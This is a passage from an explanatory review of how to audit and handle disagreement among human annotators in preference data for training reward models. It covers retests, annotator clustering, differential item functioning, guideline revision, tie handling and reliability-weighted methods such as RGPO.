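The researchers' own estimate is 18%, a minority that an average alone would have hidden. In the length example, the mean would be zero, and the standard deviation of 0.85 would show that people disagree but not who prefers what. Learning individual weights for prose from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved the AUROC by at most 1.1%, so even the most divisive feature explains little of what people choose.

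#### Testing recorded attributes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the weights differed by country, age, gender, education and politics. Preferences for prose or lists varied significantly with age, education and gender, and reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics. These results are compatible with the finding that traits failed to predict self-contradiction in PluriHarms, because two groups can have different preferences and still be equally consistent.

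The published results give p-values without the size of the differences, and in a large dataset a tiny difference can have a very small p-value. The regressions also have no term for the individual annotator, so they treat hundreds of labels from one person as independent evidence about that person's group. A safer test is to shuffle the attribute among annotators many times, keeping each person's labels together, and see how often a difference as large as the observed one appears by chance.

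An attribute can also stand in for something the dataset doesn't record. A difference between countries might come from how well people read English, especially since the researchers removed all non-English prompts. In the Pell Grant example, an auditor who has records of age and gender but not income might find a weak age effect and never learn what caused it.

### Grouping annotators by their answers

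When the recorded attributes don't explain the inconsistency, the auditor can group annotators by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this with anonymous annotator identifiers. It calculates how often each pair of annotators agrees and clusters those who agree often.

This works only if pairs of annotators have many items in common. MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, which makes about 63,000 pairs of labels. With 189 or 227 annotators, each possible pair shares only two to four comparisons on average, far too few to measure agreement. Clustering annotators by their feature weights is more practical, because it can show that two people both prefer short responses even if they saw different ones.

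The auditor also has to choose the number of clusters. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators who had labeled texts as sexist or not. By a standard measure of cluster separation, three clusters were best for the English annotators, and these clusters labeled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist. Two were best for the Spanish annotators, but one of those clusters included people who labeled anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts as sexist. The researchers had sensible reasons for using three clusters there as well, but their choice shows that the number of groups is partly the analyst's decision. Clustering algorithms will also divide a population into groups when tastes vary smoothly and no real groups exist.

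These clusters mostly separate strict annotators from lenient ones. This difference in strictness matters less for preference labels, because a strict annotator marks down both responses. An auditor can check whether clusters of annotators reflect different preferences by forming them on half of the comparisons and testing whether they predict disagreement on the other half.

### Whether groups read a criterion differently

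A retest can't show whether two groups want different things or only understood the question differently. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for differential item functioning. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that a test question functions differently if people from two groups answer it differently despite having the same level of whatever the test measures.

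In annotation, the thing to measure is the quality of a response, so the auditor compares judgements of responses that the annotators consider equally good in other respects. Suppose annotators say whether each response is accurate, clear and relevant, and then whether it is helpful. Let $m$ be the number of yes answers to the first three questions, and let $g$ be 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The auditor fits

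$$\text{log-odds of ``helpful''} = b_0 + b_1 m + b_2 g + b_3 m g$$

If the groups read "helpful" in the same way, $b_2$ and $b_3$ should be close to zero. If only $b_2$ is nonzero, the gap between the groups is constant, and if $b_3$ is nonzero, the gap changes with $m$. For example, among responses with three yes answers, 80% of one group might say "helpful" and only 50% of the other. If the groups differed only because one had a lower opinion of the responses, that group would also have given fewer yes answers to the other questions, so matching on $m$ would remove most of the gap.

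Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech. They found that, among comments estimated to be equally hateful, annotators were more likely to find elements of hate speech in those that targeted their own racial group. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a model for this kind of data that estimates the comment, the question and each annotator's severity on one scale. This way, an annotator who is strict in general isn't mistaken for one who reacts to a particular target.

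Sachdeva and colleagues' result also shows why a flagged question is not necessarily faulty. People may recognize insults against their own group that others miss. Wallin and Huang recommend inspecting a flagged question's content and purpose. The matching questions may also leave out something relevant. In the example, none of them covers emotional support, so a group that values support could produce the gap while reading "helpful" as the developer intended.

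#### Choosing the questions to match on

The method needs anchors, which are questions that both groups read the same way. Wallin and Huang show that a wrong anchor can make sound questions look faulty. Suppose two groups differ by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in their log-odds of saying yes to five questions, after matching on true quality. An auditor who uses the fifth question as an anchor will attribute its 0.8 to a general difference between the groups and subtract it from every question, which gives estimated differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.

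Both sets of numbers predict the same answers, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right. Choosing the set with the smallest total difference gives the right one here, but only because most of the questions are sound.

Most preference datasets have a single overall label and therefore no anchors. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a way to test one question using only the answers and the groups, but recommends against it when several questions are available. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) also estimates the groups from the answers, for cases where the recorded groups don't match the real ones. The auditor then has to infer both the groups and the anchors from the same labels. Wallin and Huang say that drawing reliable conclusions in that situation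 is an open problem.

### Testing a suspected cause

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) fits a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels. The paper applies this method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot responses in 350 conversations, and compares each person's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Others exposed a gap in the policy by objecting when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly settle. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because closing such a gap means deciding whose view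 to adopt.

They also tested whether the rules described real causes of the annotators' labels. They took texts that an annotator had labeled unsafe, had a language model remove the features that the rules pointed to, and asked the annotator to judge the new version. The annotators in this test were also language models, and their new labels matched the rules' predictions for most of the edited texts. But the editing model sometimes added a disclaimer instead of removing the dangerous content, so a changed label did not always show that the suspected feature was responsible.

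An auditor can run the same experiment with people. To test length, an editor shortens the longer response without removing any information, and a second person checks that the content is unchanged. New annotators from the original population then see either the original comparison or the edited one, at random. Detecting a change from 60% to 50% in how often they choose that response takes about 390 judgements of each version. The auditor should plan for that many judgements of each version from each group of annotators, because in the length example the edit would make the response less popular with one group and more popular with the other, and the pooled effect would again be zero.

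## Changing data collection and annotator instructions

The right change to a dataset depends on why its annotators disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* reports that managers often treat low agreement as annotator error, then reject large batches of work and refuse to pay for it. Rejecting work cannot help if unclear instructions caused the disagreement.

A developer also has to decide what the labels should represent. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, which enforces one interpretation, from descriptive annotation, which measures how legitimate judgements vary. Annotation for a policy on dangerous requests is usually prescriptive, because every annotator should apply the same rule, while annotation of length preferences is usually descriptive, because the developer wants to learn what users like. Stricter instructions help with prescriptive annotation,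 but they remove the variation that descriptive annotation is meant to measure.

| What the audit found | Change in collection | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of a criterion | Define the term and give examples of hard cases | Measured gains mostly with AI annotators |
| Mixed objectives | Ask a separate question for each objective and record which one each label answers | Small human experiments on question wording |
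| Missing user context | State who is asking and what they need | Higher agreement in a human study, mostly within the range of chance |
| Hidden ties | Add separate buttons for "tie" and "cannot compare" | People use a tie button most when models are closely matched |
| Careless answers | Add retests and comparisons with an obvious answer | A simple model of inattention |
| Missed factual errors | Give annotators time and tools to check facts | Closer match to verified labels |
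| Firm differences between people | Record annotator identifiers and recruit more annotators | Simulated users |

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between some of these responses. If the non-binary share is above a cut-off, the developer asks for more information. If it is below the cut-off, the developer personalizes the model when persistent disagreement is high and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. An auditor should also check for misread instructions before the developer personalizes the model, because a consistent misreading also produces a high $\tau$.

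### Defining the criterion

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual way to write instructions. Several annotators label the same items in a pilot, then the team measures their agreement and revises the guideline where the annotators differed. Annotators who join later practise on items with agreed answers. In the case of the user who has just lost their job, a revised guideline might define "helpful" as giving practical next steps, and count sympathy only if the user asks for support.

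A longer definition won't solve every problem. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* distinguishes criteria with unclear boundaries, which need tighter guidance, from criteria that overlap, which need a redesign. If annotators mark nearly every false response as both unhelpful and dishonest, more examples of each will not make the two labels independent. Adding detail can also make guidelines too long to use, a trade-off that annotation managers described in interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

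*Thomson* (2026) recommends an untested workflow for screening a guideline before the pilot. A language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it against a list of eight kinds of weakness, and a model then checks for any that remain. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) measured the effect of revision on an AI annotator, whose match to expert labels rose from 0.36 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may skip or forget parts of a guideline, so a developer should not expect the same gain from human annotators.

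### Stating the user's context

When annotators disagree because they imagine different users, the developer can describe the user to them. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how much disagreement this can resolve. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, in which each pair of responses came with two contexts that call for opposite choices. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favoured nutritional facts and history, and the other favoured the effect on the food industry.

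| Who judged | No context | One-sentence criterion | Longer scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on a sample of 100 | not tested | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Small reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Accuracy without context is near 50% by design, because each example is paired with another that has the opposite answer. Pitis and colleagues also designed the examples to be easy to judge once the context is known. The 97% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of accuracy on real prompts.

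Their results on real data suggest recording the context at the time of the judgement. GPT-4 guessed a context for 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and this raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the user had preferred, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the preferred response.

The reward model must also use the context it receives. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer low-quality responses, the small reward model still agreed with the original Chatbot Arena labels 65% of the time.

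Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tried stated context with human annotators. They added follow-up questions and answers to vague prompts. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might say that the user has high blood pressure. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair of models, and agreement is the average share who gave the most common answer:

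| Models compared | No context | Annotators saw the context | Annotators and models saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, but only the largest increase, 8.7 points, was statistically significant. The gains are larger than they appear because a two-to-one split already counts as 67% agreement. Annotators also gave fewer reasons based on surface features such as style and length.

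However, Malaviya and colleagues both showed annotators the context and had them check whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. Some of the improvement may come from these checks. A developer can adopt both changes, but the study doesn't show which one matters.

Stating the context in a prompt also means the developer has more to decide. In the Pell Grant example, annotators would probably agree if the prompt stated the student's family income. The developer would then have to decide how many prompts should describe low-income students and whether the chatbot will know a student's income when it answers.

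### Changing the question and training annotators

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can change the criterion people apply when they compare options. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers wanted some participants to judge a route by the points it collected and others to judge it by the quality of its decisions. These criteria can favor different routes. For example, a route that picks up coins while driving away from its destination can score more points than a route with better decisions.

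In the first study, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each route's value under one criterion. In the second, participants learned to calculate the criterion and practised with feedback. The third changed only the question participants were asked. The second and third studies had nine or ten people per group, as did a follow-up in which participants trained on one game and judged another.

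| Change | Points collected | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Display the value | Closer to the criterion | Closer to the criterion |
| Train annotators | Closer | Closer |
| Train on one game, judge another | Closer | No clear effect |
| Change the question | Slightly closer | No significant effect |

Displaying the value is only a proof of concept, because the true score of a response is unknown in a real project. Training is practical but can be tiring. In the follow-up, participants who had learned to calculate decision quality reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to add up points. People without training already tended to judge by decision quality, so there was less room for improvement.

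Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards points collected, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a later test, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a route ended up as well as its points. This wording had no significant effect on that criterion but moved choices towards decision quality. Developers should therefore pilot a new question and measure how it changes people's choices.

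Training annotators to follow a criterion more closely can produce a worse reward model. Participants trained to judge by points did so, but the reward models learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained participants' choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the game's scoring rules from comparisons of points.

The significance tests compared individual labels, and each person supplied dozens of them, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results. The game also had known scoring rules, which chatbot responses lack. The experiments provide evidence that wording and training can change labels, but weaker evidence that a particular wording will work for chatbots.

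When a dataset mixes objectives, it is safest to ask annotators about each objective separately and store the exact question with every answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that datasets collected under different objectives could complement one another. In a lottery, for example, judging outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions shows that buying the ticket was a poor choice.

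### Coaching an annotator to match an expert

Influence scores, which estimate whether a training label improves predictions on trusted comparisons, could also help to train annotators. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, and a novice, Bob. Both judged responses by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. If one response scores 1 point higher on correctness and 2 points higher on verbosity, Alice prefers it by 1.04 − 0.66 = 0.38. A novice with a weight of −1 for verbosity would choose the other response.

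Bob labeled 8,218 comparisons and Alice labeled 432. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used influence scores to find which labels helped or harmed the model's predictions of Alice's choices. An algorithm then compared the quality scores of the helpful and harmful labels and used the differences to adjust Bob's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. About 50 labels from Alice were enough to adjust Bob's weights accurately.

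The coaching experiment had no human participants. The simulated novice gave every quality the same score as the expert and updated the weights from thousands of influence scores at once. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators would disagree about the quality scores and would probably learn from only a few examples. A more realistic trial would show annotators some of their most helpful and most harmful labels, then test them on new comparisons. The experiment also treated Alice's judgments as correct by definition, so this kind of coaching can pass on an expert's mistakes as easily as their skill.

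### Ties, careless answers and firm differences

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) noted that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) explained that this makes the reward model misjudge how strong preferences are, even when a coin flip settles each tie. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A, 10% prefer B and 30% see a tie. Forced choices would split 75–25, which gives a reward gap of 1.10 under the Bradley-Terry model. A common extension that allows for ties gives a gap of 1.30.

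People seem to use a tie button sensibly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. If people clicked "tie" only to save effort, the rate would not depend so much on how closely matched the models are.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a careless annotator as one who judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons properly and flips a coin for the rest. When the answer is obvious, this annotator is right a fraction $(1+\eta)/2$ of the time, so a score of 90% implies that $\eta$ is 0.8. A check with 50 such comparisons gives a 95% interval for $\eta$ of about ±0.17, so it can find very careless annotators but cannot rank the rest. The answers must be obvious to everyone, or the check will exclude people with minority views.

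Carelessness also makes firm differences between annotators look smaller. Two equal-sized camps with completely firm, opposite preferences have a $\tau$ of 1. If everyone has an $\eta$ of 0.8, each annotator's average answer shrinks from ±1 to ±0.8, and $\tau$ falls to 0.64. A developer who reduces carelessness should therefore not be alarmed if persistent disagreement rises.

If annotators miss factual errors, they may need better tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators who used language models for fact-checking and background knowledge matched a verified set of labels more closely than those who didn't, particularly on objective tasks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* warns that people may adopt the model's labels as their own, which makes this help risky for matters of taste.

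When differences between annotators are stable, annotator identifiers let a developer learn each person's preferences from their other choices. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented user profiles. Their model correctly predicted 52.8% of choices without a profile, 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. GPT-4 also made the choices, so real people may be harder to predict.

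*ARGUS* (2026) used annotator identifiers to group people who were judging whether comments told a story. Kappa was 0.40 overall, and 0.50 and 0.61 within the two groups. However, the researchers grouped annotators who agreed with each other, which would raise kappa within groups even if the differences between annotators were random.

Estimating the size of a minority requires more annotators rather than more labels from the same annotators. If 20% of a population prefers short responses, a sample of 50 people estimates that share to within about 11 percentage points, and a sample of 400 estimates it to within about 4.

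### A budget for calibration

A project that is already collecting 50,000 labels can add 2,000 retests and 2,000 labels from a second annotator for 8% more labels. At the disagreement rates in the earlier example (15% on retest and 40% between annotators), $\tau$ is 0.5 and its standard error is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{2000}+\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{2000}} \approx 0.027$$

which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05. Another 1,000 labels with an abstain option would bring the total to 10% and estimate a non-binary share of 30% to within about 3 percentage points.

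This budget is enough for the dataset as a whole but not for every part of it. If the developer divides it equally among ten types of prompt, the interval for each type is about ±0.17. If the developer repeats the full measurement after changing the instructions, the chance of detecting a drop in $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.4 is about three in four.

The retests should also come from many people. Suppose 5% of the variation in whether two answers match is due to who gave them. The interval then widens only to about ±0.06 if 250 annotators each supply eight retests and eight second labels, but to ±0.13 if 20 annotators each supply 100 of each. Eight retests are too few to judge an individual annotator, though, and giving each of the 250 people 20 would take 5,000 retests.

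*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading extra labels across items. It used existing labels to predict how the rest of a panel would vote, and found that each extra vote on the same item added less information than the one before. In simulations, spreading a fixed budget evenly beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14. Spreading labels suits an audit that estimates inconsistency across the whole dataset, but an auditor who needs to settle a particular disputed comparison still has to collect several labels for it.

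*Minority Reports* (2025) considers saving money by cancelling an assignment when a model predicts that the annotator is likely to disagree with the majority. This may be efficient when each item has one correct answer. In a preference dataset, it would remove the dissenting labels that an auditor needs, so the calibration sample should be exempt.

In *Position*, the conference version of their paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that full testing is expensive but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They leave open how much testing is needed and whether filtering labels by consistency improves the reward model.

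### When instructions force agreement

An instruction to always choose the shorter response would produce almost perfect agreement and teach the reward model nothing about helpfulness. Real guidelines can also raise agreement while making labels less informative, though less obviously. A researcher interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* described a team coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team decided to label longer passages, partly because this would raise agreement. Three references to a woman's sex life in one exchange then counted as one, so the labels no longer recorded the repetition, which could affect a jury.

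Discussion can raise agreement without making the instructions clearer. In the early study of summaries that Gooding and Mansoor cite, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a second pass raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.685 to 0.731 on one task and from 0.819 to 0.892 on another. Some of the second answers came from peer revision, so annotators may have converged partly by following one another.

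Selecting for agreement also changes what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor compared their models' scores with experts' ratings of summaries. The model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement had a correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance. The model trained on a range of agreement levels had a correlation of 0.35 with factual consistency and 0.74 with relevance. Selecting for high agreement can therefore favour qualities that are easy to agree on, but the labels aren't always superficial, since factual consistency is important.

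To find out whether a revised guideline is clearer or merely stricter, the auditor should test it on new comparisons with annotators who did not help to write it. Intended users should judge the same comparisons without reading the guideline. Suppose two revisions produce these results:

| Instructions | Annotators agree with one another | Annotators agree with users |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 64% |
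| Revision 1 | 80% | 72% |
| Revision 2 | 80% | 57% |

Both revisions raise agreement between annotators by the same amount, but only the first brings their labels closer to users' preferences. Detecting the rise from 64% to 72% takes about 530 comparisons under each version. The auditor should also check how often a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response, predicts the labels. If the rule predicts them much more often after the revision, annotators may have adopted the same shortcut.

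A policy on dangerous requests may rightly depart from what users want, so the auditor should compare labels on those requests with the judgments of the people responsible for the policy. For descriptive labels, high overall agreement with users can hide harm to a minority. In the Pell Grant example, annotators who resemble the customers agree with a randomly chosen customer 68% of the time. A guideline to always reject the grant information raises that figure to 80% but lowers their agreement with low-income students from 20% to zero. The auditor therefore needs to report agreement separately for each group of users.

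## Deciding whether to learn from the preferences at all

After an audit, a developer knows more about why annotators disagreed but still has to decide what to do with their labels, and training on them unchanged is also a decision. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training losses as implicit rules for combining people's preferences, and note that machine learning systems often apply such rules without anyone checking whether they are justified.

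### The options after an audit

| Option | Best case | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | One response is clearly better and most annotators can tell | Annotators read the criterion the same way, and their answers hold on retest |
| Down-weight or remove labels | Careless answers obscure a preference that nearly everyone shares | Evidence of carelessness other than disagreement with the majority |
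| Model annotators separately | People want different things, and each can have what they want | Identifiers that link labels to annotators, and a way to learn what a new user wants |
| Collect different feedback | Ties, missing context or an unclear question caused the split | Annotators could answer a better question |
| Replace preference learning for this task | A test can check the answer, or the developer must answer for the decision | A reliable test, a written rule or an openly chosen policy |

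Even critics of preference learning accept it for some tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues think comparisons with a clear difference in quality often meet the conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people know how to trade time against comfort or correctness against brevity.

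One model for everyone is sometimes better than separate models, even when people really differ. Shirali and colleagues prefer a single model when the system can't tell users apart, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The developer then has to combine the groups' scores. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum gives a ranking that preference data can determine.

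Their result rules out maximising the score of the worst-off group. Suppose group A values two responses at 4 and 1, and group B values them at 0 and 2. The lowest score is 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the second wins. Adding 5 to both of group B's scores doesn't change which response it prefers, but the lowest scores are now 4 and 1, so the first response wins. The first response has the higher average in both cases. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs information that comparisons don't provide, such as how bad each group finds a response on a fixed scale.

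### A rule based on two measurements

To choose between three of these options, the rule that Saravanan and colleagues propose compares the non-binary share $\alpha$ and persistent disagreement $\tau$ with two cut-offs:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{query further} & \text{if } \alpha > t_\alpha \\ \text{personalise} & \text{if } \alpha \le t_\alpha \text{ and } \tau > t_\tau \\ \text{remove noise} & \text{if } \alpha \le t_\alpha \text{ and } \tau \le t_\tau \end{cases}$$

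In their synthetic experiment they set both cut-offs, $t_\alpha$ and $t_\tau$, to 0.15. Choosing the cut-offs is a value judgement that can't be settled by statistics. If a share $p$ of annotators always prefers one response and everyone else always prefers the other, then $\tau = 4p(1-p)$. With $t_\tau$ at 0.15, the developer treats a firm minority of less than about 4% as noise. With $t_\tau$ at 0.5, the developer does so for a minority of up to nearly 15%. $t_\alpha$ sets how many forced answers from undecided people a developer will tolerate before paying for better data.

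The rule also puts the non-binary share first, which can be a mistake. Suppose 40% of annotators firmly prefer each response and the remaining 20% have no preference. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.8, so the rule recommends querying further, although more questions are unlikely to change the minds of the 80% with firm views. A developer should probably do both. Because $\tau$ doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses, a tiny minority with a lot at stake can fall below any cut-off.

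The best interpretation of "remove noise" is to average over more labels. If annotators are unsure, more labels will confirm that the split is close to even, and the reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Deleting the labels on one side would make the dataset show a preference that the annotators don't have.

### Three invented audits

Three hypothetical audits each have 1,000 pairs of labels from different annotators, 1,000 retests and 500 labels with an abstain option. The rule applies to single comparisons, but few projects can collect enough retests for that, so the auditor applies it to the average for each task, with both cut-offs at 0.15.

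| | Editing work emails | Length of health explanations | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree | 18% | 44% | 48% |
| An annotator changes their answer on retest | 14% | 12% | 42% |
| $\tau$, with 95% interval | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.71) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Result of the rule | Remove noise | Personalise | Query further |
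| Decision | Train as usual, with one check | Let users choose the length | Use no preference labels |

For the emails, the developer can collect a few more labels per comparison and train as usual. The check is for persistent disagreement concentrated in a small share of the comparisons, which the average might hide. A $\tau$ of 0.08 could also arise if an eighth of the comparisons split 80–20 between two groups with firm preferences and the rest had no persistent disagreement. Those comparisons might all involve the same issue, such as how formally to address a manager, and the developer could handle them separately.

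For the health explanations, the auditor first interviews annotators to check whether they interpret the criterion in the same way. If they do, and some just want more detail than others, the developer can add a length setting and train the model to follow it. This is a mild form of personalisation because the system uses only one preference, which the user states.

The drug interaction audit shows why a developer sometimes has to go beyond the rule. The auditor sensibly starts by querying further and finds that most people who abstained didn't know enough to judge. The 190 who didn't abstain chose the medically correct response 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. More labels from the same population would not help, and neither would better instructions, because the annotators would still not know enough pharmacology. Pharmacists maintain references that list known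 interactions, so the developer should train on those and drop the preference labels for this task. The references would be the better standard even if the annotators had all agreed, because whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Does validity have to come first?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should establish measurement validity, meaning whether the answers are preferences at all, before combining them. Each of their four response types calls for different treatment. The developer excludes or down-weights answers with no opinion behind them, cautiously interprets preferences constructed on the spot and improves the questions, and repairs the task if it produced an artefact. The developer uses only genuine preferences for ordinary training or for methods that represent several points of view.

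Others think better statistics might account for the inconsistencies, whatever their pattern, by using a model with a separate error rate for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference is defensible. But they object that a single noise model can't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone who reacts to the wording of the question. They add that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive harm ratings, which ordinary noise models handle badly, though their measure of inconsistency doesn't isolate self-contradiction.

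Their objection is right about most existing datasets, but mainly because of limits in the data. One could build a noise model with a separate component for each response type, but no model can estimate those components from anonymous binary data. Retests, an abstain option and reworded questions would make some of them measurable. Ghafouri and colleagues want the same diagnostics, so anyone who prefers a richer noise model still has reason to collect them first.

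The argument that errors average out in a large dataset is weaker, because averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If undecided annotators all click the longer response, a million labels will be as biased toward length as a thousand. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common such effects are or how much they change the trained model.

### A test of reliability weighting

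Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested the statistical approach. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has one true answer, which may be a tie. It has three steps:

1. **Estimate reliability.** For each annotator, estimate the probability of giving each label when the true answer is A, B or a tie. The method guesses the true answers from the labels, updates the probabilities to fit those guesses, and repeats. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of giving the true answer.
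2. **Choose the labels.** Give each comparison its most probable true answer, and drop the ties.
3. **Weight the comparisons.** Calculate the share of votes for each response, counting reliable annotators more. If $H$ is the entropy of those shares (0 when everyone agrees, 1 for an even split), the comparison's weight in training is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right)$$

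The constant $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda$ = 1 and four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50. This weighting is mild, since contested comparisons keep more than half the weight of unanimous ones.

Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2's individual annotations. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, each with and without RGPO. Of the 36 win rates, 32 were higher with RGPO, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 significant gains were with SimPO, which performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

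For one of the models, Llama-3-8B, they also removed parts of the method. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks after training on MultiPref with DPO:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.6% | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO, all votes equal | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO, least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
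| RGPO without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weighting | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating the true answers. This step also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 1,750 fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out contested comparisons, regardless of who labeled them. Dropping the same number of the most evenly split comparisons, without any reliability estimates, would test this.

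The HelpSteer2 results suggest the same thing. The dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the file as a stand-in for the annotator. Most win rates still improved, although the method can't have learned much about anyone's reliability if those positions mix different people.

In the HelpSteer2 results, the two models scored below their starting points on four of six measures after DPO with RGPO. Developers testing ways to clean a dataset should always include the model with no further preference training in the comparison, because even the best cleaning method may produce a worse model than skipping that training.

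Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering by self-consistency helps. RGPO doesn't answer this question because its reliability score measures agreement with an inferred consensus, so an annotator who gives the same minority answer every time scores badly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't answer it either, because it used retest results only to choose test data. A developer could test this directly by training one model on labels from the more consistent half of annotators, another on the less consistent half and a third on a random half, with equal numbers of comparisons. Fresh judgements from intended users would then show whether consistency helped and which users benefited.

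### Who loses under each choice

When a developer trains as usual, minorities generally lose out, but sometimes no group gets what it most wants. Shirali and colleagues analyzed a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count, the voting rule implicit in standard preference learning, ranked the third of four answers first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

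Filtering and reliability weighting can remove or discount the judgments of people who disagree with the consensus. Suppose three annotators with a reliability of 0.8 prefer one response, and two with a reliability of 0.3 prefer the other. RGPO counts the minority as 20% of the vote instead of 40%. This is an improvement if those two are careless, but if they are the only ones who recognize an insult against their own group, the method has discounted the best-informed people on the panel. The win rates above would not reveal the loss, because an automatic judge scores each response without information about whom it affects.

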